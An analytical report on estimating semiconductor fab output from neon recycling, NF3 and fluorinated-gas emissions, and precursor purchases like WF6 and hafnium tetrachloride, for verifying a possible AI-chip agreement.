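A fab that recovers 90 percent of its neon buys about as much as a fab one-tenth its size that vents all of it. Neon use per exposure also varies by a factor of four, so an observer who knew neither the recovery rate nor the use per exposure could be wrong about output by a factor of 40. If a fab is not stockpiling or reselling neon, its purchases still set a minimum for its output, but low purchases cannot show that the fab is small.

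Even rough knowledge of the recovery rate narrows the estimate considerably. If the observer learns that the fab has no recovery system, the factor of ten disappears. If the fab has a system that recovers between 70 and 90 percent, the highest estimate is three times the lowest, because 30 of every 100 litres used are new at 70 percent recovery and 10 are new at 90 percent. Narrowing the range to between 70 and 80 percent reduces that ratio to 1.5. The higher the rate, the more precisely the observer has to know it. Mistaking 30 percent for 35 raises the estimate by about 8 percent, while mistaking 85 for 90 raises it by 50 percent.

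National statistics have the same weakness. KED Global gives South Korea's 2023 neon imports as 102,782 litres, but that figure implies a price of $163 a litre and would supply only two to four lasers for a year. The unit is almost certainly cubic metres or kilograms, which would make the total roughly 100 to 115 million litres. If the country's chipmakers relied entirely on imports and began recycling 75 percent of their neon, imports would fall to between 25 and 29 million litres with no drop in wafer output.

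Purchases can also jump when output has not changed. In Tsushima and colleagues' design, the lasers switch back to new gas if a pump fails or the filters need replacing. If a system recovers 85 percent of the gas while running but is out of service for a tenth of the year, the fab buys 23.5 litres for every 100 it uses, instead of 15. Someone watching monthly deliveries could easily mistake the increase during repairs for a new production line.

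### Finding out the recovery rate

Recycling neon creates other records of a fab's activity. Each of Gigaphoton's recyclers serves five lasers, so a fab with 50 lasers would need ten, and the number sold to a site gives a rough idea of how many lasers it has. The traps also wear out. Suzuki and colleagues decide when to replace the xenon trap by adding up the gas that has passed through it, so a supplier who knew how often a fab bought replacements could estimate how much neon the fab recycled. If a fab sends its spent gas away for cleaning, the company that cleans it can compare the gas it receives with the gas it delivered.

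These records are most useful when the fab buys from an established vendor. A state hiding a fab could instead ask a domestic gas company to build the system. The patents are public, and calcium oxide, zeolite and nickel catalysts have many other industrial uses.

A fab may find it harder to disguise its use of make-up gas. In Tsushima and colleagues' design, the controller adds the fluorine blend in proportion to the number of pulses fired, whether or not the fab recycles its gas, so recycling saves only the fluorine-free blend. If a tenth of the gas comes from the fluorine cylinder, a fab without recycling buys nine litres of fluorine-free blend for every litre of fluorine blend. It buys four litres at 50 percent recovery and one at 80 percent. A gas supplier who sold both blends to a fab could estimate its recovery rate from their ratio, and its laser use from the fluorine blend alone.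 The supplier would need to know the strength of the fluorine blend but would not need access to the fab. The method would fail if the fab mixed its own fluorine into recycled gas.

Inspectors inside a declared fab can measure the neon recovery rate directly, and they have good reason to, because an operator could understate it to hide a second line. Suppose the declared lasers use 10 million litres a year and the operator claims to recover 50 percent, so 5 million litres of new neon arrive. If the true rate is 75 percent, the declared lasers need only 2.5 million litres of new neon. At the same recovery rate, the other 2.5 million could supply a hidden line as large as the declared one.

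Flow meters can expose this. Tsushima and colleagues already include them in the design, on the fluorine supply or the exhaust pipe. The lasers do not destroy neon, so all the new gas that enters the site must eventually leave it, apart from what is in the tanks. In this example, 5 million litres would arrive, but the meters on the declared lasers would record only 2.5 million leaving. Leaks and purification losses would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The inspectors would have to seal the meters against tampering.

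### Which other gases fabs recover

The purifiers leave krypton in the mixture, so it returns to KrF lasers along with the neon. The American Chemistry Council's *EFC's Innovative Neon Gas Recycling System Advances Sustainability in Semiconductor Manufacturing* also mentions separate systems for recovering xenon and krypton, but these are for aerospace.

Recycling is starting to make helium purchases a weaker indicator of chip fabrication, as it has with neon. Samsung's *Circular Economy* describes a system that captures helium from the exhaust, purifies it and reuses it. As of 2025, the system ran on one production line and saved about 4.7 tonnes a year, or roughly 27 million litres. Cymer has also worked on lasers that need no helium to cool and flush their optics, according to Roman and colleagues.

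Fluorinated gases are much less suited to recycling than neon. SK hynix's recycling group works only on materials that come through the process chemically unchanged, such as neon, helium, hydrogen and sulphuric acid. Much of the CF4 or NF3 that a fab uses breaks up in the plasma. The fab could capture the rest, but it is mixed with reaction products and diluted with nitrogen from the pumps, and fabs usually abate it. Some of the material in deposition precursors stays on the wafer as film. A fab therefore has to keep buying fluorinated gases and precursors for as long as it makes chips, however well it recycles its neon.

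## What emission inventories say about etching and cleaning gases

Any fluorinated gas that a fab's tools fail to break up is a powerful greenhouse gas. Over a century, a tonne of SF6 causes 25,200 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of CF4 causes 7,380 times as much (Sheldon and Crimmin, 2022, *Repurposing of F-gases*). Governments therefore want to know how much of these gases chipmakers release, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a method for estimating this from the gas a fab consumes. An observer can reverse the calculation to estimate gas use from emissions, and then wafer output from gas use.

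### How a plasma etches

An etching tool lets gas into a chamber at low pressure and applies radio-frequency power to form a plasma. Electrons in the plasma hit the gas molecules and knock fluorine atoms off them. CF4, for instance, splits into a fluorine atom and a CF3 fragment, which can break up further. Free fluorine atoms remove silicon quickly but in every direction, while a chip needs holes with straight walls.

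Carbon in an etching gas helps keep the walls of a hole straight. CF4 has four fluorine atoms for each carbon and mostly etches. c-C4F8, a ring of four carbons, has only two per carbon, and its fragments also link up into a Teflon-like coating on every surface they touch. Ions striking straight down keep the bottom of the hole clear, while the coating protects the sides. CHF3 works in a similar way, because its hydrogen carries off some of the fluorine and leaves the plasma richer in carbon. SF6 has no carbon and supplies plenty of fluorine, so it is well suited to removing silicon itself. A tool can cut the vertical holes that connect the stacked chips in HBM by alternating short bursts of SF6, which deepen the holes, with bursts of c-C4F8, which coat their walls.

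Etching gas flows for as long as the step lasts, however little material it removes. Kim, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon Oxide Etching Process of NF3 and F3NO Plasmas*, fed a laboratory chamber 120 cubic centimetres of gas a minute for three minutes to etch samples 3 centimetres square. With NF3, that is 1.1 grams, roughly 180 times the amount needed to remove the sample's entire oxide film. A production wafer has almost 80 times the area, so a fab wastes proportionally far less. But a mask covers part of that wafer, and the tool uses gas at the same rate as it would without the mask.

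A fab's use of etching gas should therefore follow the number of etch steps and the time each one takes. Deep holes take disproportionately long because the etch slows as fewer ions and less fluorine reach the bottom. The deepest holes are in 3D NAND, flash memory that stores data in a stack of 200 or more layers, all of which the tool has to etch through. DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, needs deep holes for its capacitors. Logic chips have shallower features but many more patterned layers. A flash wafer could easily use more c-C4F8 than a logic wafer that goes through many more steps.

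### How NF3 cleans a chamber

Many modern deposition tools clean themselves with a remote plasma. A small plasma generator attached to the chamber splits nearly all of the NF3 flowing through it into nitrogen and fluorine atoms. The fluorine then enters the chamber and turns the coating on the walls into gas. Silicon dioxide, for example, becomes silicon tetrafluoride and oxygen. Fluorine atoms that collide with each other before reaching any film combine into F2. Other tools clean in situ, with the plasma generated inside the chamber, and much more of the NF3 passes through intact.

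*Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), lists default emission factors of 18 grams of unreacted NF3, 37 grams of CF4 and 500 grams of F2 for each kilogram of NF3 fed to a remote plasma clean. The carbon in the CF4 comes from films that contain carbon. Fluorine makes up 80 percent of the weight of NF3, so the F2 contains 62 percent of the fluorine supplied, and the CF4 and unreacted NF3 contain another 6 percent, which leaves at most about a third to remove film.

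The amount of film on a chamber's walls determines the minimum NF3 needed to clean it. A layer of silicon dioxide one micrometre thick and as wide as a 300 millimetre wafer weighs about 0.16 grams. Removing it would take 0.25 grams of NF3 if all the fluorine reacted with it, and nearly 0.8 grams if a third did. If a third reacts and the walls collect as much film as the wafer, a wafer that receives 10 micrometres of film in total accounts for about 8 grams of NF3. The NF3 used for cleaning is therefore proportional to the thickness of film a fab deposits, whether or not the fab prints fine patterns in it.

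Real use is probably many times higher. The chamber's parts have more surface area than the wafer, and a fab may keep the gas flowing after the film is gone to make sure no flakes remain. A one-minute clean at 5 litres of NF3 per minute uses 16 grams, so six cleans per wafer would use about 100 grams. The examples that follow assume a round 100 grams per wafer, which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and perhaps by more for unusual products.

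Flash memory is probably among the heaviest users of NF3 per wafer because it needs so much deposited film. A stack of 200 pairs of films at 50 nanometres a pair is 10 micrometres thick before the fab adds any wiring. High NF3 use per wafer therefore points to flash at least as much as to AI processors, and an observer who took it as a sign of an advanced logic line could pick the wrong factory.

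### From gas consumed to gas emitted

The IPCC first issued its current guidelines in 2006 and refined them in 2019. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chipmakers, recalls that the industry and EPA put years of work into that refinement (SIA (2023) was commenting on a revision of EPA's own rule). Countries can choose between coarse factors, one for each gas, and finer ones that separate processes and wafer sizes. The US rule uses the finer kind. As the eCFR's *Subpart I—Electronics Manufacturing* sets it out, a fab calculates its emissions of each gas from each process as

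*E* = *C* × (1 − *U*) × (1 − *a* × *d* × *t*)

*C* is the amount of gas the fab consumed in that process during the year. The fab calculates its total consumption by adding purchases to the stock it held at the start of the year, then subtracting what it passed on and what remained at the end. One supply system usually feeds many tools, so the fab divides the total between etching and cleaning, either by metering the gas used for each or with an engineering model that it has to check against actual consumption.

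*U* is the fraction of the gas that the process uses up, so 1 − *U* is the fraction that leaves the tool unchanged. The last bracket accounts for abatement, where *a* is the share of the gas that goes through tools with abatement equipment, *d* is the fraction that this equipment destroys while it is working, and *t* is its uptime, the fraction of the time it works. If all tools have equipment that destroys 90 percent of the gas but works only 90 percent of the time, 81 percent of the gas leaving the tools is destroyed and 19 percent escapes.

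The process also makes new fluorinated gases, which need an equation of their own:

*E*(by-product) = *C* × *B* × (1 − *a* × *d* × *t*)

*B* is the weight of by-product formed per kilogram of gas consumed, and *d* is now the fraction of the by-product that the equipment destroys. For example, etching with c-C4F8 produces 45 grams of CF4, 27 of C2F6 and 28 of CHF3 per kilogram consumed.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Table I-16 to Subpart I of Part 98* gives default values of *d*. These values and the factors for 300 millimetre wafers yield the following emissions for every 100 kilograms of gas a fab uses, assuming abatement on every tool and no downtime.

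| Gas and process | Leaves the tool unchanged | Default destruction | Reaches the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4, etching | 65 kg | 75% | 16 kg |
| CHF3, etching | 37 kg | 97% | 1.1 kg |
| SF6, etching | 30 kg | 97% | 0.9 kg |
| c-C4F8, etching | 18 kg | 97% | 0.5 kg |
| NF3, etching | 16 kg | 96% | 0.6 kg |
| NF3, cleaning in situ | 20 kg | 88% | 2.4 kg |
| NF3, remote plasma cleaning | 1.8 kg | 88% | 0.2 kg |

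CF4 survives both the plasma and the abatement far better than the other gases because its bonds are so hard to break. That would make it the easiest of these gases to detect, but its presence is weak evidence of what a fab is doing. Every other gas in the table also produces CF4, so a fab that never buys any still releases it. NF3 is not listed as a by-product of any gas, so any NF3 in a fab's exhaust must have been fed into its tools.

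These factors are averages, and regulators revise them. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Table I–4 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2013), 32 percent of NF3 survived an etch, twice today's figure, and 80 percent of CF4 did. The estimate of CF4 formed from C4F6, another etching gas, has since fallen from 270 grams per kilogram to 59. An estimate of an etching line's NF3 use based on its emissions would be half as large with the 2013 factor as with the current one.

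### A worked example in both directions

A fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month, or 240,000 a year, would use 24 tonnes of NF3 a year at 100 grams per wafer. If all of it went to remote plasma cleaning, the 1.8 percent that survives would be 432 kilograms, and the cleaning would also form 888 kilograms of CF4 and 12 tonnes of F2. If none of the tools ever processed carbon-containing films, the rule would let the fab enter zero for that CF4.

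If every tool has abatement with an uptime of 95 percent and the default destruction of 88 percent, the equipment removes 83.6 percent of the NF3 over the year, and 71 kilograms reach the air. The default for other gases from chamber cleaning is only 60 percent, so 382 kilograms of CF4 also escape.

Some abatement equipment also creates CF4, because it burns the exhaust with a hydrocarbon fuel such as natural gas, and carbon from the fuel can combine with the F2. For equipment bought since the start of 2025, US fabs must count this CF4 unless they or the manufacturer can certify that hardly any forms. The default is 116 grams of CF4 per kilogram of F2. In the example, uncertified burners would add about 1.3 tonnes of CF4, more than twice the CF4 they destroy. A fab can therefore cut its NF3 emissions sharply but release more CF4 as a result.

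To go backwards, an observer divides emissions by the fraction that escapes:

*C* = *E* ÷ [(1 − *U*) × (1 − *a* × *d* × *t*)]

Suppose the observer somehow knows that the fab released 71 kilograms of NF3 in a year and cleans only by remote plasma, but does not know how much of its exhaust the fab treats.

| Share of NF3 that abatement destroys | NF3 used per year | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
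| None | 3.9 tonnes | 3,300 |
| 83.6% (the true figure) | 24 tonnes | 20,000 |
| 90% | 39 tonnes | 33,000 |
| 99% | 390 tonnes | 330,000 |

The same 71 kilograms could come from a pilot line or from an improbably large complex. An observer could rule out the last row because nobody would overlook a site that large. It is harder to tell from outside whether a site has no abatement or 90 percent abatement.

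Destroying 99 percent of the gas over a whole year is also harder than the equipment's specification suggests. A burner that destroys 99 percent while it is running, but is out of action 5 percent of the time, lets through about 6 percent overall, more than four-fifths of it during the downtime. A state that wanted a very clean exhaust would need spare burners, or would have to stop the tools whenever a burner failed.

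In-situ cleaning also releases 11 times as much NF3 per kilogram used as remote cleaning. If the fab in the example used just a tenth of its NF3 in situ, the average fraction leaving its tools would double, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent, and an observer who assumed remote cleaning throughout would estimate twice the real output. When this twofold error is combined with a factor of four for gas use per wafer (50 to 200 grams) and a factor of 100 for abatement, the highest estimate could be 800 times the lowest, compared with 40 times for neon purchases.

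NF3 purchases avoid most of these problems, so a supplier's sales records are far more useful here than even a perfect measurement of the exhaust. Abatement happens after the gas has been used, so it doesn't affect how much a fab has to buy. Neither does the fraction that escapes from the tools. An observer with records of 24 tonnes of deliveries needs only the use per wafer to estimate the fab's output, and would put it between 10,000 and 40,000 wafer starts a month.

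### When output rises and emissions fall

Since the 1990s, the chip industry has tried to keep its emissions from rising with its output. Sheldon and Crimmin recount that in 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, an international body of chip industry associations, committed to cutting emissions of perfluorinated compounds to at least 10 percent below their 1995 level by 2010. The planned measures included switching to NF3, optimising processes, and capturing or destroying more of the exhaust. Because the target applied to total emissions, a growing industry could meet it only by emitting much less per wafer.

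A fab's emissions can fall while its output grows, so a drop in emissions does not necessarily mean that a plant is winding down. Without abatement, the example fab would release 432 kilograms of NF3 a year. If it then doubled its output and fitted abatement to every tool, with the default destruction efficiency and 95 percent uptime, its NF3 emissions would fall by two-thirds, to 142 kilograms. A fab that moved all its cleaning from in situ to remote plasma could use 11 times as much NF3 without releasing more of it than before.

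A rise in emissions is also ambiguous. If the uptime of a fab's abatement equipment dropped from 95 to 85 percent, perhaps because of a shortage of spare parts, its NF3 emissions would rise by about half with no change in production. Calculated emissions can also change when actual emissions don't, because a regulator has replaced the default factors, as happened when EPA halved the factor for NF3 etching. Comparing one year with another requires the kilograms of gas consumed and the factors applied, which an emissions total doesn't include.

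### What American fabs have to report

Subpart I of EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers electronics factories. A plant has to report if its calculated emissions exceed the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The calculation ignores abatement, so a new fab can't avoid reporting by cleaning its exhaust. A chip plant can base the calculation on either its gas consumption or its full production capacity.

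Each reporting fab must then give EPA its capacity, wafer diameter, total wafer area processed, consumption of fluorinated gases and emissions of each gas. It also lists its abatement equipment, states the overall share of emissions that the equipment destroys, and estimates within broad ranges how much of its emissions came from research. These reports include nearly every quantity in the worked example. Dividing NF3 consumed by wafer area would replace the assumption of 100 grams per wafer with an actual figure for each fab, and comparing fabs would show how much that figure varies between logic and memory. EPA can do this calculation, but an outsider would need it to release both the NF3 and wafer figures, and companies ask regulators to keep figures like wafer output confidential.

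To keep the factors up to date, the rule also requires the larger emitters that make wafers above 150 millimetres to describe, every five years, how new processes and finer features have affected their emissions, and to supply any measurements they have made. The next assessment is due in March 2028.

Abatement values depend heavily on certificates. To use the default destruction figures, a fab needs documents from the supplier and has to run the equipment within the manufacturer's specifications, which may cover the flow of nitrogen through the vacuum pumps. That nitrogen dilutes the exhaust, and too much of it can make the gas harder to destroy. SIA's *comments on EPA revisions to Subpart I of the GHG Reporting Rule* (2022) opposed a proposal that fabs certify the calibration of those flows, arguing that it would cost tens of millions of dollars without affecting the accuracy of the estimates.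 The industry has an interest in lighter rules. For an inspector relying on *d*, the value may come from a test of the equipment model rather than of the fab's own burner. The rule also lets fabs measure the gases in their exhaust stacks and calculate emissions from those tests instead.

An agreement on AI chips could borrow this reporting system for declared fabs. Suppose a fab declares 20,000 wafer starts a month and runs another 5,000 on a hidden line that uses the same gas supply. Its NF3 purchases would be 25 percent too high for its declared wafers. A change of product could cause a difference that large, so inspectors would learn more by comparing the fab with its own past than with other fabs. They would also want the model the fab uses to divide its gas consumption between tools, because a hidden line would show up there as gas that no declared tool had used. The operator could still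 falsify the purchase records, so inspectors would have to check them against the supplier's.

The American data may soon stop. In 2025, EPA proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting, including reporting by electronics manufacturers, according to Manufacturing Dive. As of mid-2026, EPA had not finalized the repeal and appeared to be planning a further delay to the reporting deadline, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. When EPA extended the deadline, it noted that the rest of the rule was unchanged.

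Oregon and New York, which both have large fabs, have written their reporting rules to stay in force after a federal repeal. New York expects its first reports in June 2027, for emissions in 2026. It converts emissions to carbon dioxide equivalent using each gas's warming effect over 20 years, while the federal programme uses 100 years, so the two sets of figures are best combined using the kilograms of each gas. None of these programmes would reveal a fab in another country, but the factors and ratios learned from American fabs would help an observer interpret gas purchases elsewhere.

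### Other users of the same gases

Plant-level emission reports show which factory released a gas, unlike national totals. Most fluorinated gases have larger sources than chipmaking. Electric utilities and the makers of their equipment bought 80 percent of the SF6 produced between 1996 and 2003, according to Sheldon and Crimmin. Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 generate about 20,000 tonnes of CHF3 a year worldwide as a by-product, and aluminium smelters release CF4. Sheldon and Crimmin also note that when researchers compared countries' reports with concentrations measured in the air, half the world's emissions of hydrofluorocarbons such as CHF3 were missing from the reports.

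NF3 is more specific, since chip factories use nearly all of a country's NF3 that display and solar factories do not. If an observer knew only that display and solar factories use between 20 and 50 percent of the total, the estimate for chips would range from 50 to 80 percent, a factor of 1.6. That uncertainty is modest compared with the other unknowns, but in a country with a large display industry it could still be many times the amount a single fab uses.

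The uncertainty is larger for emissions. The default destruction efficiency is 60 percent for display and solar factories and 88 percent for NF3 from cleaning in chip fabs. For each kilogram of NF3 that leaves its tools, a display factory with abatement would therefore release more than three times as much as a chip fab. A national total for NF3 emissions probably gives displays too much weight, and a new panel factory could raise it while chip output stayed flat.

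### Cleaning without NF3

A fab could stay out of the NF3 records by cleaning with something else. Elemental fluorine, F2, is the most direct substitute, because the fluorine in NF3 does the cleaning. F2 is toxic and extremely reactive, so it is hazardous to ship, but a fab can make it on site by passing an electric current through a mixture containing hydrogen fluoride. F2 is not a greenhouse gas, so emission inventories don't list it. Under the US rule, its use shows up only indirectly, through the CF4 that forms when unreacted F2 passes through a burner. A fab that treated its exhaust with water or a solid absorbent instead would avoid forming this CF4.

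F3NO, a molecule of nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, is less developed. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, it etched silicon dioxide at about 95 percent of the rate of NF3 on average, and faster than NF3 at low power and pressure. They expect it to break down much sooner in the atmosphere than NF3, which lasts about 500 years, so it would leave less of a trace in the air. However, they tested it on small samples on an electrode rather than by cleaning a real deposition chamber. Three of the team worked for SK Materials, a Korean gas company that helped make and supply the F3NO.

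For a state building an undeclared fab, F2 looks like the better choice. The fab would order hydrogen fluoride, which it needs anyway for cleaning wafers, and its NF3 purchases could fall close to zero. However, the fab would have to qualify every deposition tool with the new gas, and some toolmakers might not support the change. To use F3NO, it would have to find a company able to make the gas in quantity, and because F3NO has so few buyers, a large order would probably attract more attention than one for NF3.

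## Which deposition precursors point to advanced chips

A fab can swap NF3 for another source of fluorine because none of the fluorine has to stay on the wafer. A deposition precursor is harder to replace because it supplies the atoms of the film. A fab that uses hafnium oxide in its transistors has to buy or make a hafnium compound. Such compounds have few buyers outside chipmaking, and old production lines don't need them, so they might distinguish an advanced fab from an old one better than neon or NF3.

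### Two ways to grow a film

In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), the precursors react on a hot wafer for as long as the tool supplies them. To deposit tungsten, for example, the tool feeds in WF6 and hydrogen. The tungsten stays on the wafer and the fluorine leaves as hydrogen fluoride. The film's thickness depends on temperature, gas flow and deposition time.

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits the reaction into two halves. For hafnium oxide, the tool first lets in a pulse of hafnium tetrachloride vapour. The molecules bond to the surface but not to each other, so they stop sticking once they have covered it. An inert gas then purges the excess. A pulse of water vapour turns the layer into oxide, and a second purge completes the cycle. Each cycle adds roughly 0.1 nanometres, so a 2 nanometre film takes about 20 cycles. The process is slow, but it coats the walls of a deep, narrow hole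 as evenly as the top of the wafer, which advanced transistors and memory cells require.

An ALD tool sets the thickness of a film by counting cycles, and inspectors in a declared fab could use the same count to check how many wafers it has processed. Suppose the fab declares 240,000 wafers a year, each with one 20-cycle hafnium film, but its tools have logged 6 million cycles. That is enough for 300,000 wafers, so the operator would have to explain the other 60,000. Test wafers and chamber conditioning would account for some of the difference. Precursor purchases indicate wafer output less exactly than cycle counts do, because each pulse contains more vapour than the surface can hold, and the excess varies with the recipe.

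### From silane to hafnium

A film's thickness multiplied by the wafer's area, 707 square centimetres, gives the film's volume. Density and chemical formula then give the weight of precursor needed to form it. The table lists this weight for one plausible film or dose of each kind. The weights are minimums, since no tool turns all its precursor into film.

| Precursor | Film or dose assumed | Least precursor per wafer | Other buyers | Chips that need it |
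|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silane | 1 micrometre of silicon | 190 mg | Solar cells, display panels | All |
| TEOS | 1 micrometre of silicon dioxide | 540 mg | Paints, casting moulds | Nearly all |
| WF6 | 0.3 micrometres of tungsten | 660 mg | Few | Nearly all, flash above all |
| Germane | 30 nanometres of silicon with 30% germanium | 4 mg | Some solar cells | Advanced logic, some radio chips |
| Hafnium tetrachloride | 2 nanometres of hafnium oxide | 2 mg | Few | Logic from about 45 to 28 nanometres onwards |
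| Arsine | One dose of 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre | 0.1 mg | LEDs, solar cells | All |

Silane and ammonia are not specific to advanced chips. Together they make silicon nitride, which solar and display factories also deposit, over far larger areas than a chip fab does. Ammonia is also a fertiliser ingredient. In his ChinaTalk interview, Jackson describes almost all specialty gases as commodities, with suppliers competing on price to deliver identical silane. A fab could therefore split its orders among several sellers. TEOS (tetraethyl orthosilicate), a liquid that fabs vaporise to deposit silicon dioxide, is no more specific to advanced chips than silane or ammonia.

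Fabs use arsine in tiny quantities, but that doesn't make it specific to advanced chips. Diborane, which supplies boron, is more interesting because it slowly turns into heavier compounds in the cylinder, so a fab that uses it needs regular deliveries. But a fab can also implant boron from boron trifluoride, which lasts much longer in storage.

Germane is a better indicator of the newest chips. Logic makers have used it since the 90 nanometre generation to strain the silicon in transistors, which speeds up the current. The latest transistor design begins with a stack of alternating silicon and silicon-germanium layers, so it needs more germane. But some radio chips made on old equipment also contain silicon-germanium.

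Hafnium oxide insulates the gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off. Intel introduced it at 45 nanometres in 2007, and other logic makers had followed by 28 nanometres. A buyer of hafnium precursor is therefore unlikely to be running an old, simple production line, but the purchase would not distinguish a 28 nanometre line from a 3 nanometre one. DRAM makers use zirconium compounds to insulate the capacitors that store each bit, including those in HBM. Other ALD precursors are much less specific, since solar factories buy trimethylaluminium and the pigment industry uses titanium tetrachloride in bulk.

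Governments already watch some hafnium exports, because reactor control rods contain the metal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear-related exports, lists hafnium compounds that are more than 60 percent hafnium by weight. That includes hafnium oxide, which is 85 percent hafnium, but not hafnium tetrachloride, which is 56 percent. An agreement on AI chips could cover hafnium tetrachloride too by lowering the threshold.

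### How much WF6 a wafer needs

WF6 is the precursor with the best public figures. On logic wafers, fabs mostly use it to deposit tungsten in the small holes that connect transistors to the wiring above them. The fab coats the whole wafer and polishes off the excess, so the amount of WF6 needed depends on the wafer's full area. If we assume a total tungsten thickness of 0.3 micrometres, the film weighs 0.41 grams and takes at least 0.66 grams of WF6.

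Flash memory uses far more tungsten, and the volume rises with the layer count. If each layer holds 25 nanometres of tungsten and covers half the wafer, 200 layers equal a solid film 2.5 micrometres thick across the whole wafer. Most flash makers fill the gaps for all the layers in one process, through slits cut down the stack, so more layers do not necessarily require more deposition steps, although TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026) relays a Korean report that a 200-layer design involves around 200 deposition cycles.

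World consumption suggests that far less than a third of the WF6 becomes film. TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026) puts the chip industry's use at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year. That is about 59 grams for each of 128 million wafers, the 2021 total used earlier for neon. If every wafer were 200-layer flash, the film would account for only 5.5 of those grams. If one wafer in seven is flash and the rest resemble the logic wafer, 2.3 percent of the WF6 becomes film.

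| | Logic wafer | 200-layer flash wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten in the film | 0.41 g | 3.4 g |
| Least WF6 needed | 0.66 g | 5.5 g |
| WF6 bought if a third becomes film | 2 g | 17 g |
| WF6 bought if 2.3% becomes film | 29 g | 240 g |
| Yearly purchases at 20,000 wafer starts a month | 0.5–7 tonnes | 4–58 tonnes |

Much of the missing gas probably goes straight into the exhaust, because a tool has to oversupply WF6 so that enough reaches the far ends of deep gaps. Some deposits tungsten on the chamber walls, which the fab later removes with NF3. The assumed films may also be thinner than the real ones, and the industry total may include gas that suppliers lose or hold in stock. The world average makes the higher end of each range more likely, but the estimate for a single fab is still uncertain by about a factor of 14.

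Not knowing whether a fab makes logic or flash adds a factor of eight to the uncertainty in its estimated wafer output. A logic fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month would buy about as much WF6 as a flash line with 2,400. SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026) reports, from Chinese customs data, that China sent about 20 tonnes to Malaysia in two months. At the higher rates in the table, that would supply about 85,000 flash wafers or 700,000 logic wafers. The data don't show which kind of wafer the gas was for, or whether a distributor sent it on to another country.

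### The shortage of 2026

Techcet forecast in 2022 that WF6 supply could tighten by 2025–2026, according to Semiconductor Digest. A trade dispute worsened the shortage when it came. More than 80 percent of the world's tungsten comes from China, and in January 2026, amid tensions over Taiwan, Beijing restricted exports to Japan. Japan's April tungsten imports from China were half their 2025 monthly average, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited by Ma in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* China's WF6 exports also fell, to about 64 tonnes in January and February, with none going to Japan in February.

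Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make roughly 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes of WF6 a year, about a quarter of world output. In April, the Korean outlet The Elec reported that they had warned the Korean chipmakers Samsung and DB HiTek of possible disruption. TrendForce cites a forecast by the trade site ChemNet that both companies will halt production permanently from July, while Ma describes a plan to suspend it. Heinlein (2026) wrote in *Targeted cut* on 1 July that Japanese producers "are shutting down".

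Kanto Denka's forecasts make a temporary or partial cut seem more likely than a permanent halt. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), a presentation to investors in late May, mentions no stoppage. It forecasts that the parent company's sales of specialty gases will rise from 42.9 billion yen to 65.5 billion (about $420 million) in the year to March 2027, with higher sales in the second half than the first. Those sales include NF3 and other gases, and higher prices could hide a fall in tonnage. The company also makes WF6 at a plant in China that has begun selling to Japan, but it expects only about 4 billion yen from everything that plant makes.

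Prices rose sharply, but the size of the increase depends on the series. Ma gives a June price of more than 1,700 yuan ($251) per kilogram for 5N gas (99.999 percent pure), three times the price a year earlier. SMM's *Popular electronic specialty gas products see daily price changes* (2026) quotes an analyst who expected June to average 1,760 yuan. Chinese customs figures, by contrast, show an average of $149.79 in April, only 28 percent higher than a year before but three times the March figure. March must have averaged about $49, less than half the level of April 2025. Monthly exports are so small that a few contracts, or a change in the mix of grades, can move the average that much. One month of customs prices could therefore easily show a surge or slump that didn't occur in the wider market.

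### Did the price separate logic from memory?

The cost of tungsten could account for most of the increase without any change in chip output. An official at Peric, China's largest WF6 producer, said that rising raw-material prices started the increase, according to gmt8press' *Raw material prices skyrocket driving the price hike of tungsten hexafluoride* (2026). The same news flash gives a peak price for tungsten powder of 2.3 million yuan per tonne in the first quarter. WF6 is 62 percent tungsten by weight, so at that price each kilogram contained about 1,420 yuan of metal, nearly three times the roughly 520 yuan that a kilogram of 5N gas had cost a year earlier. Powder prices later fell somewhat, so demand and lost supply must have helped keep the gas expensive.

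Buyers outside chipmaking also ran short of tungsten. In April, the toolmaker Mitsubishi Materials Hardmetal told customers that it would limit orders (*Notice on Order Restrictions for Our Products Due to Tungsten Supply Shortages*, 2026). Prices of other chip materials rose too. In *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, Chen (2026) attributes the increases to a combination of demand for advanced chips, conflict in the Middle East and Chinese export controls.

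Demand for tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) grew for both logic and memory chips. Liang (2026), in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*, credits AI chips, advanced logic and 3D NAND. In September, Liu (2026), in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*, pointed to memory makers' new capacity in South Korea, the United States and China. Sales records also point more to memory than to logic. TrendForce reports that Chinese memory makers account for more than 60 percent of purchases from Peric. Kanto Denka Kogyo's annual earnings release, *2026年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026), lists Samsung and the flash maker Kioxia as the company's two largest customers, though those figures cover all its fine chemicals.

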